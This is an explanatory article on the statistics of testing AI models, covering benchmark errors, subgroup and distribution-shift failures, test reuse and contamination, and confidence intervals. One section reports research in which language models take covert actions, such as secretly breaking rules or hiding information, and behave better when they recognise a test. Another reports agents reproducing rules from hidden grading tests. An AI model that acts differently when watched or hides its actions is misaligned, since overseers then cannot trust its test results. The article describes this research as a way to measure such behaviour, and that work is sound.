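A recent correction to FrontierMath suggests that mathematical problems are not safe from this either. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians, that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test language models. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the outcome of the full review, which it dates to 12 June.

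| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The corrections and removals affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. With so many faulty problems, a model's score could reflect the test's errors as much as the model's ability. Comparisons between models seem to have been affected less. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short summary on a news aggregator, the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This is plausible, because every model that solves a faulty problem correctly loses a point. But a user who needs to know how often a model is wrong, not just which model is better, needs a test with correct answers.

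### Subgroups that the average hides

A low average error can hide a high error in a small group. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and for 25% of the others. Its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%. In a clinic where the proportions are reversed, it would be wrong for 23% of patients, even though its error within each group is the same.

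A subgroup test applies the same inequality to each group separately, with n as the number of test cases in that group, so smaller groups have wider margins. If 400 of the 10,000 held-out patients belong to a group, the margin for that group is 6.1 points. If the hospital checks ten such groups and wants all ten limits to hold at once with 95% probability, it can use δ = 0.005 for each, which widens the margin for a group of 400 to 8.1 points.

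The tester also has to know which groups to examine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, visible in the X-ray. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one.

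The network would be most useful for patients without a drain, since their doctors may not yet have found the problem. The original labels did not record drains, so the researchers had to label them themselves before making the comparison. Testing subgroups by age or sex would not have revealed the difference, and the network had no list of predictors that might have provided a clue.

### Tests on a different population

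The inequality applies to the population that supplied the test cases. If only a small part of the deployment population is new, the model's overall error can rise only slightly. Suppose 3% of a hospital's patients next year come from a newly opened ward, while the rest resemble the patients in the test. Even if the model is wrong about everyone in the ward, its overall error can rise by at most three percentage points. But if another hospital uses the model, all the patients are new, and the original test no longer gives a useful limit on the error.

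A test under distribution shift uses cases from a source that supplied no training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for such tests. One of them contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to recognise tumours. The researchers trained networks on images from three of the hospitals. The networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out images from those three hospitals, but 70.3% on images from one of the other two.

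The held-out set from the training hospitals contained about 33,600 images. If these had been independent, Hoeffding's margin would have been 0.7 points, yet accuracy fell by almost 23 points in the new hospital. The held-out images were not independent, because they came from the same 30 tissue slides as the training images. The 93.2% accuracy on them may therefore be too high even for new slides from the same hospitals.

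Part of such a drop could also occur because the new hospital's images are harder to classify. To find out, developers can train another model on some of those images and test it on the rest. If that model does well, the difficulty of the images does not explain the drop.

Banks and hospitals can often run an easier version of the test by training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. This shows how well the model performs after changes that have already happened, such as new equipment or a recession. A good result in one new hospital, or one later year, does not guarantee a good result in the next. To make a statistical claim about new hospitals in general, the developers need a random sample of hospitals, and n is then the number of hospitals. With five hospitals and δ = 0.05, the margin is 55 points.

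### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The readmission regression cannot do this, because it receives nine numbers about a patient, and the same nine numbers always produce the same forecast, in a test or in a hospital. A language model receives long texts, and an artificial test often contains clues, such as an unlikely company name or an overly convenient temptation. Its training data also includes text about AI testing.

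Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models judged a situation to be a test. In one experimental training run, the rate of these signs rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But an unknown part of this drop occurred because models recognized that they were being tested. When the researchers altered the models' reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were in a test, and more if they did not.

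Testing can understate how often a model fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes for real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 8.2%, which is still close to 10%. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although its behaviour in deployment has not changed. A larger test set would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

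This is a form of distribution shift, but it is harder to detect than a change of hospital. A tester can compare scanners or patient records, but may not know which details a model treats as signs of a test. The written reasoning helps only when the model writes that it may be in a test, so the measured 20.6% could be an underestimate. Testers can make their cases more realistic, for example by building them from records of actual use.

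### What official documents require

The EU's AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including models that assess a person's creditworthiness. In the wording adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the groups of people the system will be used on and take account of the place and setting of use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Neither article sets a minimum number of test cases or a maximum error.

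These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, reports a delay of 16 months, to December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and of 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that the amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. That could make subgroup tests easier, since a developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity.

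In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators published *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced 2011 rules for bank models and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The ways it lists to check a model include tests on data from outside the training sample and from other periods. Under the guidance, validation generally happens before first use, but a bank with an urgent reason to start earlier should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also calls for critical review by experts independent enough to be objective, like the verifier in Langford's game.

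The guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance covers regressions and most neural networks but excludes generative AI, including language models, on the grounds that the technology is new and changing rapidly. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, does cover language models. It describes a method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. Its use would be voluntary, and public comment on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

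## Test data the model or its developers have already seen

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single model that its developers froze before testing. In practice, developers usually compare many models on the same held-out set and use the scores to decide what to build next. Language models may also have seen the test itself, because they learn from text collected across the internet. In either case, the test data has influenced the model, so its test error may be lower than its true error.

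### Many models, one test set

Suppose 1,000 models each guess the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Every model has a true error of 50%, but the luckiest will have a test error of about 48.4%. Adding the margin for a single model, 1.2 percentage points, gives an upper limit of 49.6% on its true error, which is too low because the true error is 50%.

The union bound corrects for this. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, one fixed model's test error falls short of its true error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). For k fixed models, the probability that this happens to any of them is therefore at most k × exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a limit that holds for all k models at once, with probability at least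 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(k/δ) / (2n))

With k = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(k/δ) is about 9.9 and the margin is 2.2 points. The limit for the luckiest coin-tosser becomes 50.6%, which is correct. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, a million models would need a margin of only 2.9 points. A hospital can therefore test a thousand candidates and keep the best, provided it has fixed all of them before seeing any score.

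### Choosing the next model from the last score

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed what can happen without that condition. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no outcome, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the cases formed the training set and half the held-out set. A simulated analyst compared each measurement's correlation with the outcome in the two sets. The analyst kept a measurement only if both correlations had the same sign and exceeded a minimum size, then built a model in which 500 of those measurements voted.

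The model scored over 63% on the held-out set but did no better than guessing on new cases, so the held-out score was 13 points too high. About 5% of the measurements, or 500, had passed the analyst's check by luck. Each had a correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out outcomes, but the analyst had selected measurements whose correlations all helped on those particular cases, and the model added up their 500 votes.

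A union bound over only the models tested fails here because the final model depends on earlier results. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a test on n cases has n + 1 possible scores, so if a developer uses a fixed rule to choose each model from the previous scores, the kth model could be any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different models. A union bound must cover all of them, including those the developer never builds. On 10,000 cases, the margin is 6.6 points for the tenth model and 68 points for the thousandth, which makes the test useless as a guarantee.

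### A held-out set that developers can reuse

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can only put questions to the program, such as how accurate a model is. For each question, the program does the following:

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
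2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out answer is close to it. The program adds a little random noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out exactly how close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

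The noise makes the program differentially private, which means that changing any one held-out case barely changes the probability of any answer. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual cases can't fit a model to their quirks. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment using Thresholdout with a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. In a second version, where 20 measurements did carry information about the outcome, the analyst still found a good model.

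The formal guarantee requires far more data than this experiment used. By the paper's formula, answering 1,000 questions to within four points with 95% confidence would take about 11 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Most developers still use ordinary held-out sets, so it matters how much harm reuse does in practice.

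### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same sources and gave people the same labelling instructions. They then retested dozens of published models, all of which did worse on the new test sets than on the originals.

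| Test | Model | Error on old test | Error on new test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 14.4% | 26.9% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best model on the old test | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 points |

Chance cannot explain increases this large, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures and a 95% interval of at most about one point either way. Either developers had fitted their models to the old test pictures, or the new pictures were harder. Later models lost fewer points than earlier ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If fitting to the test were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their designers had more earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were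 slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old ImageNet test.

The newer models kept their lead on the new test, which they would have lost if the progress on the old test had been an illusion. These rankings are stronger evidence than the relative increase in error, which was larger for the best CIFAR-10 model than for the older method. The best model's error nearly tripled, while the older method's less than doubled.

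Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison, because their organisers usually split one test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner at the end. A large gap between the two scores suggests that contestants fitted their models to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 such competitions and found little sign of such fitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores matched closely across all submissions. In the remaining competition, the organisers had not split the data properly at random.

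Roelofs and colleagues also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, where fitting to the test should be worst. In one of the largest competitions, which asked contestants to predict insurance purchases, public scores were about one point too high. Larger gaps occurred in a competition with only 90 public test cases and in one whose roughly 4,000 cases came from seven people. Kaggle may also be an unusually favourable setting, because contestants know that only the private score counts. A company that advertises its score on a public benchmark has less reason to avoid fitting to it.

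### Why reuse has done so little damage

One explanation is that researchers keep testing similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, whereas models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would have matched on 62%. If a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as an old one, testing it adds little chance of a misleading score. For models chosen in advance, the ordinary union bound already allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures with a margin of error of one percentage point. Taking the similarity into account allows about four times as many at the same margin.

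Repeated submissions can also overfit a test more easily when it has fewer possible answers. On a yes-or-no test, an attacker can submit sets of random guesses, reverse those that score below 50% and take a majority vote. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 60%, but its accuracy on new data would still be 50%. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so knowing that a guess is probably wrong leaves 999 alternatives. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that the number of submissions needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. When they attacked ImageNet with help from a good existing model, their best attack gained only about three percentage points in 5,000 submissions. A test of hospital readmission predictions has only two categories,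 so it lacks this protection.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, doubt that these explanations are conclusive. They object that Feldman and colleagues proved their result for an unnatural data distribution, and that a calculation based on similar models assumes that models make independent mistakes on hard cases, which is not easy to check. They also warn that a remade test set can easily differ systematically from the original, and that nobody can remake a test of rare or one-time events, such as stock price movements.

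Arora and Zhang offer an upper limit on a model's true error that needs no new test set. They count the bits needed to tell an expert how to reproduce the model, assuming the expert knows everything published before the test set existed and nothing since. With b bits one can describe at most 2^b models, so a union bound over all of them covers the model, however its designers arrived at it. For ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier with a measured error of 4.49% when allowed five guesses per picture, they estimated between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted. The resulting limits on the true error ran from 7.4% to 9.5%.

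This limit is useful, though it can be twice the measured error and covers only errors from reusing the test data, not those from harder pictures. It also requires a short description of the model. For a language model, that description would have to include any training text written after the test appeared, since the text may contain the answers.

### When the model has trained on the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and a model gets all of those right but only 60% of the others, it scores 68%. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions would give the same inflated score. Developers can search their training text for copies, but a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders often have no access to the text. Even when developers confirm a leak, they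 can't tell from that alone how much it changed the score, because the model may not have retained the leaked material.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to ten copies solved almost as few problems as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's. Training on more fresh text reduced the effect.

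The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, regardless of the number of copies. Choosing the models' output words more randomly also removed most of the gain, because one wrong word can disrupt a memorised solution. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, so they could not measure how much the random seed matters.

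But rewording does not always expose contamination. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, half database queries and half Python programs. Each task was missing one value, which the model had to choose from four options. The right choice came from a private list and could not be worked out from the task, so a model without the list could only guess.

Singh then trained two adapters for each model and type of task. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Singh trained one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Singh could then test every task with an adapter trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

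| Model and task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain (points) | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Paraphrasing a task left the gain almost unchanged, and changing its surrounding names and structure reduced the gain in only two of the four cases. A likely reason for the difference from the MATH experiment is that Singh's models had to remember only one value for each task, while the MATH models had to reproduce a whole solution. The models also differed greatly in size and training. Rewording a multiple-choice question may therefore not remove the advantage a model gains from having seen it.

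Users cannot correct a real test score by subtracting the gains in the table. Singh repeated each training record 32 times and used tasks that a model could not solve by skill. On a real test, a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The experiment also used one training run per adapter, so the intervals around these gains do not include variation between seeds.

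### Leaked questions in public models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for contamination in four publicly downloadable base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the complete question, any options and the reference answer all appeared in the output and had not been in the input. One model even reproduced a spelling mistake from the original test.

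They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong. The table also shows the share of leaked questions in HumanEval, a programming test, and OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
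| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It is hard to explain how a model could write out whole questions and answers, including a spelling mistake, without having trained on them. The corrected scores and the new ranking are less certain, because the scoring rule is harsh on some questions and lenient on others. ERNIE's score on HumanEval drops from 100 to 3.66, although it could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them. A model, however, keeps full credit for any question it memorised but did not write out.

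The same researchers also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, compared with one task for Kimi K3. In a separate trial, the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonising music. Its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the instructions gave none. Some of these rules could be good guesses, since vocal ranges follow conventions, and an automatic judge did the counting. The evidence of leaked tests is therefore weaker for agents than for the base models.

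### Private, fresh and sequestered tests

Keeping a test private prevents its questions from spreading across the internet. But if a company runs the model on its own servers, the tester has to send the company the questions and trust it not to keep them for training. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find, because outsiders can't check the answers. And if developers receive a score after every attempt, they can fit their models to a private test without seeing a question.

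Writing new questions after a model's training has ended rules out contamination for that model. Singh lists LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as benchmarks that regularly add recent questions. The protection lasts only until developers collect new training data. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them does not prove contamination. In the ImageNet study, choosing slightly different pictures changed scores by 11 to 14 points, even though the researchers tried to match the original. Testers can avoid part of this problem by running old and new models on the same fresh questions, but the older model may be the only one not trained on similar material.

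A sequestered test keeps the data in a closed environment and runs the model there. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST applies the same measurements to every model. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme's road map includes hundreds of tests and a public table of results with measures of uncertainty.

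This removes the need to send questions to a developer, but participation is voluntary, and the programme started with results from only one model. NIST also relies on suppliers having kept their data private before handing it over. If developers can submit improved versions after seeing their results, repeated use of the test data becomes a problem again, and the margins for models chosen in advance no longer apply.

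A hospital can make a fresh test from its own records, using patients discharged after the model's training ended. No developer can have trained on their outcomes, and the cases come from the population that the model will serve. But with 1,000 independent discharges a month, it takes a year to collect enough cases to bring the margin of error down to 1.1 points, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

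## Confidence intervals for a test score

On 1,000 discharges, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 points for every model, whatever its test error. But test error varies less from sample to sample for a model that is wrong for 8% of patients than for one that is wrong for half of them, and an ordinary confidence interval takes this into account. If the hospital's model makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 patients, the usual 95% interval for its true error is 6.3% to 9.7%, or 1.7 points either way. However, the usual interval relies on an approximation that can be badly wrong on small tests, while Hoeffding's limit holds for any sample size.

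### The usual formula and small tests

Let p̂ be the share of n independent cases that a model gets right. The usual interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The square root is the standard error. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution over repeated samples. The multiplier is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every language model score. Evaluators commonly put the highest score in bold, often without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

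For a model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval of 90.7% to 99.3%. If the model answers all 100 correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 98% would get all 100 right about 13% of the time. For a model with that accuracy, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 87% of repeated samples, a rate called its coverage.

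The trouble is that the formula estimates the spread of results from the same lucky or unlucky score that it is supposed to correct. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It goes through every possible true accuracy p, computes the standard error from p, and keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

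(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Right answers out of 100 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 95 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

For the model with a true accuracy of 98%, Wilson's interval has a coverage of about 95%, as it should.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared several kinds of interval on simulated tests, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test cases, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval did well even on the smallest tests, as did a Bayesian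 interval computed by assuming every accuracy is equally likely and then updating on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all true accuracies, and the errors are worst near 0% and 100%. Strong models often score near 100%. Hard tests also tend to be small, because experts have to write the questions. A model that solved 40 of the 43 remaining problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier would get a normal interval of 85.4% to 100.6%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval would be 81.4% to 97.6%.

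### Questions that come in groups

Both formulas assume independent cases. When cases come in groups, such as one patient's discharges, the score varies more than the formulas allow. The extra variation depends on the group size m and the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how similar results are within a group. ρ is 0 if two results from one group are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always agree.

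If single results have variance σ², the sum of m independent results has variance mσ². In a group, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different results adds a further ρσ². The variance therefore grows by the factor

(mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) / mσ² = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For the hypothetical patients whose five discharges always gave the same result, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5.

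Miller measured the effect on real tests using Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, taking the grouping into account raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The design effect is therefore about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. A tester therefore needs to measure the similarity within groups, not just the group size.

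Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time in different ways and recorded how a small language model's average score varied over 1,000 draws.

| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of usual 95% interval | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
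|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the score varied more than three times as much in the last row as in the first. With ten templates, the interval missed the true score almost half the time.

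The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten versions per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7. The 100 problems therefore give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The estimate from the measured standard deviations is lower, at 100 × (2.65/9.24)², or about 8. The two figures differ because Qiu drew the 100 templates without replacement from a limited pool. Scores vary less when a draw uses up much of the pool than they would with 100 independent questions, which also explains the 99% coverage in the first row. For a comparison with independent questions, 13 is the better estimate.

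Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, adds a term to the variance for every pair of results from the same group. Resampling whole templates works on the same principle. Both methods estimate the differences between groups from the groups in the test, so they become unreliable when the test has few groups. Qiu found an extreme case in SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in a sample came from one project, intervals from resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample.

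Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same test, and multiplies the usual standard error by the square root of the design effect. On the grouped samples, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for GSM-Symbolic, and to 94% or 95% for SWE-bench Verified. But when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage of the widened intervals for ten templates was still only 76%. The GSM-Symbolic results also come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the SWE-bench analysis used 129 submitted systems.

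A hospital faces the same choice when it collects test data. A thousand discharges from one ward may be less informative than 300 spread over many wards. The hospital can check this with a pilot sample from several wards.

### Two models on the same questions

Buyers often want to know which of two models is better, more than they want either model's exact score. Suppose both models answer the same 500 questions, with these results:

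| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| A wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Model A scores 84% and model B 80%. An analyst who treats the scores as coming from separate tests would add the two squared standard errors and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points, which includes zero, so A's lead could be due to chance.

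A paired comparison uses the difference between the models' results on each question. This is +1 for the 40 questions that only A got right, −1 for the 20 that only B got right, and 0 for the other 440. The average difference is still four points, but its standard error is the standard deviation of these 500 numbers divided by √500, or 1.5 points. The interval becomes 1.0 to 7.0 points, and A's lead is now larger than chance would easily explain. The interval is narrower because the models agreed on 440 questions, and a hard question that both get wrong lowers both scores without changing the difference between them. Pairing would also narrow the intervals for comparisons between Mania and colleagues' ImageNet models, which made similar mistakes.

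Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models. One leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 maths problems but trails by 3.1 points on 164 programming tasks and by 2.7 points on 2,500 MGSM questions. Only the maths lead is statistically significant, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. The paired intervals for the other two differences, −7.2 to +1.0 and −6.1 to +0.7, both include zero. Choosing the model that wins more tests would mean choosing the one with no statistically significant lead.

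Leaderboards usually rank many models. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each extra comparison is another chance for a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to this case. It treats each model's score on each question as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that all models share, and noise. With two models, this gives the same result as a paired comparison.

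The analyst first runs a single test of whether the models differ at all. If it finds a difference, the analyst compares the pairs using a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% false-positive rate by the number of pairs and follows from the union bound. In simulations with four equally good models, pairwise comparisons found at least one false difference 19% of the time without the correction and 4% of the time with it.

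Mandujano Reyes then compared six public language models on 1,497 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without the correction and three with it. One of those three was no longer significant when the analysis also grouped the questions by subject, which gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. A leaderboard ranking these models from first to sixth would therefore give far more detail than the data support.

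### These questions or all questions like them

An interval also depends on which accuracy the tester wants to estimate. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average performance on a test's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. Even benchmark accuracy is uncertain if the model generates its answers partly at random.

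If a model answers each of n independent questions K times, the variance of its average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

(variance between questions + average variance of repeated answers / K) / n

For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears because the questions are fixed. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance of repeated answers to the same question is 1/6. A 100-question test then has the following standard errors.

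| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

A tester can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like by collecting more answers per question. For generalized accuracy, extra answers soon stop helping, and only more questions will reduce the standard error much further.

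For this reason, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose each model answers the 100 questions 100 times, and model A's average is two points higher. The interval for the difference on these questions is about 0.9 to 3.1 points, so A is almost certainly better on them. But if A's advantage varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for similar questions in general is −2.1 to 6.1 points, and B might score higher on another 100 questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the research, says that some pairs of real models differed in this way on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

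A hospital that wants to know how a model will handle future patients needs generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer who wants to know whether an update changed the results on a fixed set of questions. An interval for one can mislead when used for the other. For example, an interval based on the standard deviation of single answers divided by √n is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

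The opposite mistake occurs when a leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which models complete 89 tasks by running commands on a computer. Using the published intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models could be told apart. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to the computer, none could.

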